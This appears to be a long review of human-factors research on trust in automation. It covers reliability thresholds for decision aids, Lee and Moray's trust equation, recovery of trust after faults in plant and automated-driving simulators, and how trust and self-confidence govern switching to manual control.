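Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that people tend to do worse with an aid that is right less than about 70 percent of the time than with no aid. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon based this figure on 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task both with an imperfect aid and without one. A comparison scored +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored +2 or −2 because performance at one level of reliability was significantly better or worse than at another level that already differed from no aid.

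Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

This scoring discards a lot of information. A large benefit in a small study can score 0 because it is not statistically significant, while a tiny benefit in a large study can score +1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using effect sizes, which express the difference in performance in standard deviations. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they obtained

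$$d = 7.11\,r - 4.64$$

where $r$ is the aid's reliability and $d$ is the benefit of having it. The benefit is zero at a reliability of about 65 percent, close to the earlier estimate. But the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the benefit.

The evidence that bad aids do harm is also narrow. All the negative effects in the new analysis came from two studies by the same research group with similar tasks, one of them the gauge experiment. Without them, there would be no crossover point to estimate. In another study, aids that were right 67 percent of the time improved visual search performance by about three standard deviations.

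In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested alarms on both sides of the supposed 70 percent threshold. Their 65 engineering students flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched four gauges. Some had no alarm for the gauges, and others had one that caught between 69 and 94 percent of malfunctions. Even with the 69 percent alarm, students and alarm together detected more malfunctions than students did alone. But this alarm did not free the students' attention, since they spent as much time looking at the gauges as students without an alarm. They also lost their early lead in steering, though they finished no worse than the others. All of the alarm's errors were misses, so the result may not apply to a system that often gives false alarms.

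A single reliability threshold is especially misleading for rare events. The detector in the base-rate example is right in 95 percent of cases although 84 percent of its alarms are false, and a device that never sounded would be right in 99 percent. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed the Conflict Probe. Its reliability was above 72 percent if they counted many aircraft pairs that it had correctly left unflagged, and below 39 percent if they counted none. They also looked for a threshold based on the share of alerts that are true, but the studies showed no reliable relationship between that share and how much an aid helped.

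High reliability also does not guarantee that people will benefit much from an aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people classified signals with help from an aid that indicated how certain it was and would be right about 93 percent of the time if it leaned towards neither kind of error. People and the aid performed poorly together, and people used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgements.

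## How quickly does trust recover after a failure?

At the simulated milk plant, one good trial restores most of the trust lost to a single fault, and the rest returns over several more trials. These estimates come from an equation that Lee and Moray fitted in 1992 to their operators' trust ratings, which had fallen sharply after pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Experiments with automated cars have also found that trust drops suddenly and then recovers within minutes.

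### Lee and Moray's equation

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the equation to predict how far combat pilots would trust a cockpit aid that had failed. The original version, which they reprint, is

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

Here $T_t$ is trust on trial $t$, rated from 1 to 10, and $P_t$ is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. $F_t$ is a code for the size of the fault. It is 0 if the pump works properly, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 if the pump misses the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent.

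Suppose the plant runs for a long time without faults and performs at 80 percent. Trust stops changing when its value on one trial equals its value on the next, which happens at

$$T = \frac{(0.062 - 0.013) \times 80}{1 - 0.570} \approx 9.1$$

If the pump develops a fault of code 4 for a single trial, trust falls by 0.740 × 4, or 3.0 points. On the next trial the pump works again. Carryover alone would leave trust 0.570 × 3.0, or 1.7 points, below where it started, but the term for the previous trial's fault adds back 0.296 × 4, or 1.2 points. The remaining gap is half a point, and it shrinks by 43 percent with each further trial.

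A real fault usually spoils some milk as well. If performance drops from 80 to 60 on the faulty trial, trust falls by a further 0.062 × 20, or 1.2 points. The equation predicts these ratings:

| Trial | Fault only | Fault and a 20-point drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| During the fault | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| First trial after | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Second trial after | 8.8 | 8.6 |
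| Third trial after | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Fourth trial after | 9.0 | 8.9 |

Operators regain 83 percent of the lost trust on the first good trial if performance held up, and 77 percent if it did not. John Lee told Raeth and Reising that each trial lasted six minutes, so operators would regain nearly all of the lost trust within half an hour.

Poor performance lowers trust for longer than the fault itself does. One trial later, 36 percent of the effect of lost performance remains, compared with 17 percent of the fault's effect. In this example, the fault therefore causes 70 percent of the initial drop in trust but only about half of the drop that remains after the first good trial. Trust should recover more slowly after a fault that spoils a lot of milk than after an equally large one that the vat absorbs.

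In these figures, only a small part of the lost trust is slow to return, which qualifies the common claim that trust recovers slowly. Trust does take longer to return than to fall, and Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on the same kind of simulated plant, that the effects of "transient and continuous faults" were spread over several trials. The predicted recovery looks very different from that of the Beta model, in which one heavily weighted failure can take twelve successes to offset. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a success, because an operator can see the pump work many times in a six-minute trial.

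### What the equation cannot show

The equation assumes that trust recovers completely. Because trust carries over at a rate below 100 percent, the effect of any temporary fault eventually fades to nothing. The equation could not have represented operators' trust settling permanently at 8.6 instead of 9.1. It is therefore better evidence of how fast trust recovers than of whether it recovers fully.

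The model also treats every fault alike: a second fault of the same size lowers trust as much as the first, and trust recovers just as quickly. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding faults and performance from two or three trials back did not improve the fit, and concluded that people in this experiment used information from no further back than the previous trial. Older events still have some influence through the previous trust rating, but only 6 percent of that influence is left after five trials. The experiment had faults at only two points, so its data could hardly show whether people become less forgiving after a fifth or sixth fault.

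The numbers are approximate in other ways. At a steady performance of 90, the equation predicts trust of 10.3 on a scale that ends at 10. It also uses evenly spaced codes for unevenly spaced fault sizes, so an increase from 15 to 20 percent has the same predicted effect as one from 20 to 30 percent.

It is also unclear whether recovery depends on the number of trials or on elapsed time. Raeth and Reising applied the equation to a simulated three-hour combat mission in 12-second steps, which makes everything happen thirty times faster than in the original experiment. They acknowledge that six-minute steps would have been more accurate. Someone who needs to see a task completed several times may regain trust quickly in a fast machine and slowly in one that does a single job per hour.

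They also replaced the previous trial with a weighted average over a longer period, assuming that experienced pilots consider more of a machine's history. In a mission with seven failures, the simulated experienced pilot lost less trust than the inexperienced one but took 17 minutes longer to regain 90 percent of full trust. No pilots took part, so this result follows from the assumption and is not evidence for it. As in the Beta model, considering a longer history reduces the trust lost after each failure but also slows the recovery.

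### Recovery while the fault continues

In Lee and Moray's equation, trust can rise even during a chronic fault once operators learn to work around it, because $P$ measures the combined performance of the operator and the automation.

If the code 4 fault is permanent and performance falls from 80 to 60 and stays there, trust eventually settles at about 2.7. If the operators then learn to control the plant despite the fault and bring performance back to 80, trust rises to about 5.0. It remains 4.1 points below its original level because the pump is still as faulty as before.

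Moray told Raeth and Reising that the faults in the experiment combined a constant error with random variation, so operators could have corrected for only the constant error.

Whether the partial recovery in trust is justified depends on what the operator is trusting the pump to do. A pump with a known, correctable error can still help to pasteurise the milk, so some recovery is reasonable. But performance would also return to 80 if the operator ran the faulty pump by hand. The equation would then predict the same rise in trust in the system, although good performance under manual control is a poor reason to trust the pump in automatic mode.

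### Noticing that the machine works again

After an acute failure, operators first have to learn that the machine has recovered. Their trust then has to catch up with what they have learned. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built both delays into a model. Leaving out random variation, its two main steps are

$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{C_{n-1} - B_{n-1}}{b}, \qquad T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n$$

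$C$ is the machine's true capability, $B$ is the operator's belief about that capability, and $T$ is trust. The number $b$ describes how hard it is to judge the machine from its display. If $b$ is 1, belief matches the machine's capability one step later, and if $b$ is 100, the operator can barely detect a change. The number $s$ is the share of the gap between trust and belief that closes at each step. Gao and Lee set $s$ to 0.5, following an earlier study with a similar task.

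They compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteuriser for 38 four-minute trials. One group heard continuous sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the other heard unrelated noise. Trust changed faster after automation faults in the group that heard the informative sounds. In the model, a $b$ of 2 suited the informative sounds and a $b$ of 10 suited the noise.

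Suppose a failure has reduced both belief and trust from 1 to 0.5, and the machine then works perfectly. After five steps, trust is back to 0.95 if $b$ is 2 but only to 0.67 if $b$ is 10. The operators are equally willing to forgive in both cases and differ only in how clearly they can see that the fault is over. Gao and Lee chose the values partly by searching for a good fit, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its size.

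Better information should also make trust fall faster when a machine fails. Designers would accept that if they want trust to follow the machine's actual condition, but might not if they only want people to keep trusting it.

Lower trust can help people notice when automation improves. In the last of four experiments in the 1992 dissertation, as in Muir and Moray's study, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. The extra checking helps only if they have left the automation running, because they may not be able to see how well it performs while they are in manual control.

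### Cars that swerve

Participants in the milk plant experiment rated their trust only once per trial, so the data cannot show how trust changes in the first minute after a failure. Manzey and colleagues' 2012 experiment collected even fewer ratings, only five per person according to Yang and colleagues.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust more closely. Forty drivers with little or no experience of automated driving sat in a simulator that steered and kept its speed by itself on a motorway. They could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Each completed three drives of about 15 minutes. At eight points in each drive, the experimenters asked them to rate how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7.

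The failures came in the third drive, when the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds and then drove normally again. For half of the drivers, the swerves came about 4 and 9 kilometres into the 33-kilometre route, and for the others about 22 and 27 kilometres into it.

Drivers lost about a third of their trust on average. The team tracked recovery in the 20 drivers whose failures came early. Their trust began to rise within seconds of the end of the second swerve, kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings, and returned to its earlier level before the drive ended. Judging by the speeds involved, full recovery took roughly ten minutes of normal driving.

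The figure of "a third" depends on how the trust scale is numbered. A driver who goes from 6 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 has lost 33 percent, but on a scale from 0 to 6 the same answers would be 5 and 3, a loss of 40 percent. A comparison of ratings from 20 people also cannot rule out a small lasting loss. Every driver met failures in the third drive, so nobody knows how much higher trust might have been by the end if the car had driven perfectly.

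The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses, which recorded how they divided their gaze between the video and the road. They checked the road more as soon as the car failed and less as soon as it worked again, but their trust took longer to recover. Taken at face value, this means that drivers returned to their videos before their trust had fully recovered.

Ebinger and colleagues had expected checking to fade as gradually as trust recovered, and they are not sure the difference is real. They averaged eye movements over whole minutes, and the figures cover only 19 drivers, so they could have missed a slow decline. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that drivers can quickly see from a glance at the road whether the car is in its lane, but can tell much less about whether it will swerve again in five minutes. They could therefore stop checking while still doubting that the car will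 stay in its lane.

### Malfunctions and takeovers

The two simulator experiments in Kraus and colleagues' *The more you know* included some drivers who experienced no malfunction. Their trust can be compared with that of drivers who did, to see whether the second group catches up.

In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while an automated car overtook other vehicles on a motorway. After each overtaking manoeuvre, they rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a shortened version of the Jian scale. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them. It gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and the person had to drive manually until the automation was available again.

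The second experiment had 47 participants and also varied what they knew in advance. Some learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also went through such a stop in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode. Average trust developed as follows:

| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | One rating later | Last rating of the main drive |
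|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, not explained | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, no explanation | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |

(The groups without a malfunction gave their ratings at the same points in the drive.)

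An unexplained malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, and one successful overtaking manoeuvre reversed nearly all of that drop. By the end, people who had experienced a malfunction did not trust the car significantly less than those who had not, and in the first experiment their average trust was higher. Trust had returned to its old level and then grown about as much as it would have without the malfunction.

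The losses were much smaller than among the drivers whose car swerved. This is plausible because a car that announces a problem and pulls over fails in a controlled way, whereas one that enters another lane without warning could cause a crash. But the two teams asked different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Part of the dip may also be a measurement artefact, because Kraus and colleagues used a longer questionnaire for the rating just after the malfunction, and trust fell by about a tenth of a point at that rating in two of the three groups that had no malfunction.

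Trust hardly changed in the group that had received the explanation, and the explanation did not lower their initial trust in the car. Kraus and colleagues conclude that a malfunction does less harm when people know that it can happen and why. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They found a significant dip and recovery among the 11 people without the explanation and none among the 12 with it, but this does not establish that the groups differed.

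The practice stop may have helped more than the explanation did, but the first experiment is evidence against this. Everyone in it had gone through a similar stop in practice without learning the reason for it, and their trust still fell by 0.6 points when the real malfunction came. This comparison is between different experiments, though, and a direct test would need one group with only the explanation and another with only the practice.

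The first experiment also tested takeover requests, in which the car reaches the limit of what it can do and asks the driver to take control. The car is working as designed, but the driver may see its request as a sign of weakness. Across both groups, the first request lowered trust from 5.5 to 5.3, but trust returned to 5.5 after the next stretch of automated driving. The second request, near the end, lowered trust by 0.6 points in the group that had no malfunction and by 0.2 in the group that had one. Trust then fell slightly further in both groups instead of recovering.

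People may forgive one interruption but start to see a pattern in the second. That would contradict Lee and Moray's equation, in which repeated faults reduce trust no more than the first. But trust was rated only once more after the second request, using the longer questionnaire instead of the short one used for the previous two ratings, so the continued fall may come from the change of questions. Ebinger and colleagues cite studies in which trust recovered between one takeover request and the next, or by the next drive.

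### Early and late failures

Researchers disagree about whether a failure damages trust more at the beginning of a session or near the end. Two experiments by the same robotics group seem to have produced opposite results.

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot in difficult conditions that made them depend on its automatic mode. The robot became unreliable at different times in different runs. In questionnaires after each run, people reported less trust if the unreliable period had come late. In 2013 the group asked people during each run to report changes in their trust, and added up the answers. By this measure, trust was lower if the unreliable period had come early. The group concluded that questionnaires given after a run do not show the trust lost to early failures.

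Ebinger and colleagues argue that the second method is also flawed. If a failure comes late, the run ends before trust has recovered, so it records only part of the period of low trust, whereas after an early failure it has time to record all of it. The sum will therefore be lower for early failures even if late ones do just as much damage.

Both findings can come from people who react in the same way. In an invented example, two operators each rate their trust twelve times on a seven-point scale. Both start at 6, drop to 4 when the robot fails, and recover by half a point per rating. They differ only in when the failure happens.

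| | Failure at the third rating | Failure at the eleventh rating |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of all twelve ratings | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Last rating | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Both failures lower trust by two points, and trust would take equally long to recover from either. A researcher who looks at average trust will conclude that the early failure did more damage, while one who looks at the last rating will conclude that the late failure did. The second operator actually has less trust at the end, because there has been no time to recover. The usual explanation for the effect of late failures is that people give too much weight to recent events when they look back, which may happen but isn't needed to explain this example.

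A questionnaire after the run may also measure something other than trust in the robot. Desai and colleagues found that drops in reliability changed how people judged their own performance, and that people's trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator who finishes badly may give the robot a low score partly because they are dissatisfied with the whole run.

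In the experiment with the swerving car, Ebinger and colleagues avoided these problems by comparing drivers' ratings just before and just after a failure. They expected early failures to reduce trust more than late ones, because drivers would not yet know the car well enough to understand them. But trust fell by 30.9 percent after an early failure and 34.6 percent after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

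This is the best test of the question so far, but it does not prove that timing is irrelevant. Drivers' reactions varied so much that the results are compatible with late failures reducing trust by up to 19 percentage points more than early ones, or up to 12 points less. Even the early failures came in the third drive, when everyone had already spent about half an hour with automated driving. The experimenters told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but it is hard to know whether they set aside what they had learned from the previous two.

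The two robot experiments therefore probably contradict each other because of how they measured trust. There is no good evidence that people who have some experience with a system react more strongly to a failure at one point in a session than at another. But the Beta model predicts a larger drop in trust when a failure comes in someone's first minutes with a machine, and the navigation study by Fox and Boehm-Davis suggests that a bad start can have lasting effects. The swerving-car experiment did not test such early failures.

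### Full and incomplete recovery

In most of these experiments, trust recovered because the failure was brief, nobody was hurt, and people then watched the machine work properly. Jieun Lee likewise concludes in a thesis that error-free operation can restore trust after a fault. When trust did not fully recover, one of these conditions was usually missing or the measurements stopped too early.

A chronic fault is the clearest case, because operators keep seeing signs of it. Repeated small signs of trouble could have a similar effect. In the second drive of the swerving-car experiment, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times without leaving its lane. Average trust was 3.8, compared with 5.7 in the first drive, a drop about as large as after a strong swerve. The drifts were not the only reason, since the second drive also had heavy rain and poor visibility, and drivers believed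 that half of their payment depended on how well it went.

Danger may also limit how far trust recovers. In Raeth and Reising's model, a pilot's trust cannot return to its old maximum while the threat remains high. They call this a conjecture and say that Riley's experiments partly support it. They also see some indication in Riley's work that trust may never recover completely. The driving experiments provide little evidence about the effect of danger, because a swerve in a simulator carries no risk of injury. Drivers who had nearly crashed on a real road might need far longer than ten minutes to regain trust.

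Full recovery is not always desirable. Unlike the researchers, the drivers did not know that the second swerve would be the last. By the end of the route, their simulated car had entered another lane without warning twice in 33 kilometres, which would be a terrible record for a real car. About 24 kilometres of normal driving after the second swerve was a reason to think that the car had improved, but hardly a reason to trust it as much as before.

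## When does lost trust make people switch to manual control?

An operator who has lost trust in an automatic pump may still leave it on automatic, because controlling it by hand could go worse. In Lee and Moray's 1994 study with the simulated milk plant, operators tended to use the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not.

How much trust an operator can lose before taking over therefore depends on how well they think they could do the job themselves. Lee and See report that trust in this study was independent of self-confidence, so an operator can lose trust in the pump without feeling more or less able to run it by hand.

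### An equation for the use of automation

Lee and Moray summarised their findings in an equation. How much an operator uses automation now depends on how much they used it a moment ago, how far their trust exceeds their self-confidence, their general bias for or against automation, and chance. With simpler symbols, the version that Raeth and Reising reprint is

$$A_t = \phi\,A_{t-1} + w_1\,(T_t - S_t) + w_2\,B + w_3\,e_t$$

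Here $A_t$ is the percentage of control that the operator gives to the automation on trial $t$, $T_t$ is trust, $S_t$ is self-confidence, $B$ is the operator's bias and $e_t$ is a random influence. The weights $\phi$, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ determine how much each of these matters.

John Lee reports in his 1992 dissertation that this kind of model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in operators' use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment confirmed that the model also worked with different faults. In that experiment, the biases estimated from operators' behaviour matched their general attitudes towards automation, so the bias term seems to measure something real.

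The 60 to 86 percent includes the contribution of the operator's previous behaviour, so it doesn't show how much trust and self-confidence explain. Suppose someone runs the pump automatically for 30 trials and by hand for the next 20. Predicting that each trial will be like the one before would be right 48 times out of 49, without any information about trust. Measuring how much trust and self-confidence add would require comparing the full model with one that contains only past use and bias.

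### Two operators, one failure

The same loss of trust can affect two operators differently. In an invented example, $\phi$ is 0.6, $w_1$ is 0.8, bias contributes a constant 20 points, and chance has no effect. With these values, an operator whose trust equals their self-confidence eventually uses automation half the time. Both operators start with trust of 80 out of 100, and a failure lowers it to 55, where it stays.

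| | Confident operator | Unconfident operator |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 70 | 40 |
| Trust minus self-confidence, before | +10 | +40 |
| Trust minus self-confidence, after | −15 | +15 |
| Use of automation before the failure | 70% | 100% |
| First trial after trust falls | 50% | 92% |
| Second trial | 38% | 87% |
| Third trial | 31% | 84% |
| Eventually | 20% | 80% |

Both operators lose 25 points of trust, but only the confident one ends up working mostly by hand. The unconfident operator still uses the pump most of the time, so a researcher who looked only at that operator's behaviour would underestimate how much the failure had damaged trust.

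Raeth and Reising found a similar contrast when they simulated combat pilots whose cockpit aid failed twice. The experienced pilot left 29 percent of the workload to the automation during the first failure and 14 percent during the second, while the inexperienced pilot left 41 and 34 percent. Raeth and Reising made the experienced pilot more responsive by giving the gap between trust and self-confidence a weight of 0.80, compared with 0.33 for the inexperienced pilot. They set self-confidence to 100 minus the current danger for both pilots, so it does not explain the difference.

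Their version also departs from the rule that people switch to manual control when trust falls below self-confidence. With their weights and a neutral bias, trust must exceed self-confidence by 50 points before either pilot leaves half the work to the automation. The rule describes a tendency in Lee and Moray's data, and the equation reproduces that tendency only if the bias term is the right size.

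### Tests outside the milk plant

De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) tested the rule with a computer program for planning routes. Participants planned ten routes by hand and let the program plan ten others. The experimenters varied how many errors occurred with each method. Participants then chose freely between the two methods for six more routes. Errors by the program lowered trust in it, and errors in manual planning lowered self-confidence by a smaller amount. The difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted how often people chose the program.

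This is better evidence than the milk plant study, because everyone had tried both methods equally often before choosing. In the milk plant, operators who preferred manual control from the start had less experience of the automation, so their low trust could have been a result of their choice as well as its cause. De Vries and colleagues also found signs that people are biased towards trusting their own abilities more than the system's. If people's own errors lower their self-confidence less than a machine's errors lower their trust in it, they will tend to prefer manual control even when both methods are equally good.

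Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz studied the same comparison in drivers, reported in full in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). They had 48 people who knew Seattle make four simulated trips, two through Seattle and two through an invented "New City" with the same road network rotated by 90 degrees. Before driving each of a trip's seven stretches of road, drivers had to ask a navigation aid how heavy the traffic was, and afterwards they rated their trust in the aid and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. They started each trip with a possible $15 bonus and lost money for slow routes and heavy traffic.

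The aid was always correct on the first two trips. On the last two, it was correct on 71 percent of the stretches of road for half of the drivers and on 43 percent for the others. Drivers' self-confidence averaged 76.6 in Seattle, where they knew the roads, and 71.7 in New City. Even when the aid was perfect, they lost more of their bonus in Seattle ($10.34 per trip) than in New City ($8.67). They asked for about the same amount of information in both cities, so they seem to have used it less in Seattle.

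In the experiment, average trust fell below self-confidence only in Seattle, the familiar city, and only when the aid made errors. Drivers there had started with more self-confidence, so they could come to prefer their own judgement without losing more trust than drivers in the unfamiliar city. These results support a narrower claim than Lee and See's summary, which says that errors reduced trust and reliance more in the familiar city. Familiarity had no overall effect on trust, and errors did not widen the difference between the cities in trust minus self-confidence. Errors also increased drivers' losses less in Seattle, probably because drivers there were already close to the maximum loss of 13 dollars per trip.

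The point where trust falls below self-confidence is an uncertain guide to when people switch to manual control, because it depends on subtracting one rating from another. If each rating has a random error of about 5 points and the errors are unrelated, the difference has an error of about 7. According to the Federal Highway Administration report, the difference also behaved less consistently than either trust or self-confidence alone. It is also unclear whether 60 on a trust scale means the same as 60 on a self-confidence scale, as it must if people switch when the difference is zero.

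The most recent tests are three experiments in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023). In the first, people managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. Those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the work harder did not increase automation use, but it did not lower self-confidence either. If people decide whether to switch by comparing their trust in the automation with their self-confidence, a harder task should change their behaviour only if it changes one of the two.

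In the second experiment, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels and was again linked to trust and self-confidence. But Patton measured both attitudes only at the end, so they could partly reflect how much people had used the automation. In the third experiment, which used the same task, people's use of the automation depended on how demanding they felt the work was and on changes in trust minus self-confidence.

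Together these studies are fairly good evidence that self-confidence matters, in tasks as different as running a pump and finding a way through traffic. They are weaker evidence for the exact form of the rule. Raeth and Reising suggest giving trust and self-confidence separate weights, since a ten-point loss of trust may not have the same effect as a ten-point gain in self-confidence. Researchers could then test whether the two effects are equal instead of assuming they are.

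### Risk and experience

Victor Riley, then a researcher at Honeywell, studied how people use automation in abstract laboratory tasks with no direct connection to a real system. His results suggest that danger makes people less willing to use automation once it has proved unreliable. Raeth and Reising report that in the fourth experiment of his 1994 dissertation, danger affected trust only after the second failure.

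The effect of danger is hard to predict from self-confidence alone. Raeth and Reising assumed that pilots feel less able to cope as danger rises, and so hand over more of the work. Riley's results suggest the opposite for automation with a bad record. In the swerving-car experiment, Ebinger and colleagues likewise counted an average of 3.3 takeovers under high risk and 1.3 under low risk. People also respond to danger differently. Raeth and Reising mention a stunt performer who said that only dangerous stunts made him feel really calm, and they considered letting danger raise self-confidence in some pilots.

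Experience can also favour either manual control or leaving the automation on, depending on whether people are used to the task or to the automation. Drivers who know a city are more confident in their own routes, so they need the navigation aid less. According to Lee and See, the pilots in Riley's study, who were used to automation, had less self-confidence than the students.

Parasuraman and Riley concluded in their 1997 review that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict. Lee and Moray's equation partly avoids this problem by including a bias estimated for each operator. Estimating that bias requires a record of the operator's behaviour, so a designer cannot do it for a customer who has not yet used the product.

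### Operators who do not switch

People may stay in a control mode even when it is clearly failing. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that very few operators switched to automatic when disturbances in the milk plant interfered with manual control. The others kept control themselves, even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. Switching on the automation took no more keystrokes than giving a manual command, so effort cannot explain why they stayed in manual.

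When faults made automatic control impossible, by contrast, operators did switch to manual. Lee and Moray interpret this as a bias towards staying in manual control. The comparison is not quite even, because operators have little choice when an automatic controller can no longer do the job, while those struggling by hand can always hope that the next adjustment will work. Operators may also have expected that the automation could not handle the disturbance either. Whatever the reason, designers who count on automation as a backup have a problem, since operators may not turn to it when they most need it.

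This persistence is one form of what researchers call inertia, which comes from the equation's term for past use. The confident operator in the example loses the 25 points of trust by the first trial after the failure, but use of the automation takes several more trials to fall from 70 percent to near 20.

Riley described a second pattern to Raeth and Reising, in which pilots turn automation off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it works again. It applies to pilots who can do the task by hand and use automation mainly to save themselves work, because the automation's failure matters more to them than its recovery. Raeth and Reising say that Riley's data support this. The reasoning implies that pilots who cannot do the task themselves, or have no time for it, will instead turn the automation back on as soon as they can.

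People can stop using automation quickly and return to it slowly even if they respond to failure and recovery in the same way. Suppose the confident operator's trust falls from 80 to 55 for one trial and then returns to 80. The equation has no special rule for failures, but it predicts that use of the automation will drop immediately from 70 percent to 50, then rise to 58, 63 and 66 percent over the next three trials.

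A longer failure would better test whether people are reluctant to switch back to automation. If trust stays at 55 until use has settled at 20 percent, then jumps back to 80, the equation predicts that use will rise to 40, 52 and 59 percent, in steps the same size as those by which it fell. If people return more slowly than this, they are reluctant to switch back beyond ordinary inertia.

### How distrust can sustain itself

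The equation models trust as a response to events outside the operator's control, but the operator's choice of mode also determines what the operator sees. A failure can therefore start the same loop as a bad first impression. The operator takes over, no longer sees the automatic controller at work, and gets no new reason to trust it. Practice may also improve the operator's manual skill and self-confidence, so trust would have to rise even higher before the operator tried the automation again.

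The loop, combined with the rule about trust and self-confidence, can quickly magnify a small difference between two people. Suppose two operators both have self-confidence of 60 and switch to manual as soon as their trust falls below it. One trusts the pump at 80 and the other at 76, and the same brief failure lowers each operator's trust by 18 points. The first operator's trust falls to 62, so the pump stays on automatic and the operator sees it work again. If each good run closes 30 percent of the gap between trust and 90, that operator's trust rises to 70, 76 and then 80 over three runs. The second operator's trust falls to 58, so that operator takes over and trust stays at 58. The difference between them has grown from 4 points to 22.

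Lee and See argue that such feedback can drive people to use either fully automatic or fully manual control. They also suggest it as one reason trust did not fully recover when the automation improved in Lee and Moray's earlier experiment. In Jieun Lee's milk plant, three of the nine operators always ran the pump by hand and three never did. This looks like an example of the first effect, but those six may simply have had strong preferences from the beginning. To show that the feedback is responsible, researchers would have to force some distrustful operators to use the automation and see whether they later chose it more often than distrustful operators left in manual control.

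The strength of the loop between trust and use depends on what the automation does. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four types of automation, which gather information, analyse it, select a decision or carry out an action. The loop is strongest for automation that carries out actions, such as pump controllers, and weaker for automation that gathers information, because people can check information without acting on it.

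The drivers in Seattle and New City could do this. They had to request a traffic report before each stretch of road and then saw the traffic for themselves, whether or not they had let the report influence their route. Their trust fell after inaccurate reports and rose again after accurate ones. They also asked for more reports on the trips where some were wrong, 34.8 on average against 27.3. In the loop, distrust leads people to collect less evidence about the automation, but these drivers collected more. (The unreliable trips always came last, so part of the increase could have another cause.)

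Even so, their trust did not always recover fully, and it recovered less when the aid was wrong more often. The loop cannot be the reason for this incomplete recovery, since these drivers kept seeing how the aid performed. When trust fails to return after a run of errors, people may have correctly concluded that the machine is unreliable.

People can also break out of the loop. Operators sometimes switch modes to learn how a system behaves, even though they know this may temporarily lower performance. They may lose confidence in themselves after a bad spell of manual control, or become too busy to continue it. Others may tell them that the system works. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, false alarms no longer slowed people's responses once they heard a rumour that the alarm gave fewer of them than it really did. Accurate reports from colleagues could presumably inform operators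 who never see the automation running. A designer might do the same by showing operators, during manual control, what the automatic controller would have done.

### When taking over is the right response

Switching to manual control is disuse only if the automation would have done better, taking into account what else the operator could have done with the time. An operator who takes over from a failing pump is doing a supervisor's job. Right after a failure, taking over can be correct even if the automation is better on average, because the fault may still be present.

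Suppose the plant scores 90 with a working automatic pump, 60 with a faulty one and 80 under manual control. If the probability that the fault persists is $p$, the automatic pump will score $90 - 30p$ on average. The operator should take over if this is less than 80, which happens when $p$ is more than one third. Now suppose that manual control also takes attention from other work, a loss equivalent to 5 points. Manual control is then worth 75, and the operator should take over only if $p$ is more than one half.

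Operators can thus go wrong when they compare trust with self-confidence. They may misjudge the pump or overrate their own skill. They may also judge both correctly but overlook how manual control affects the rest of their work, a mistake that better-calibrated trust would not prevent.

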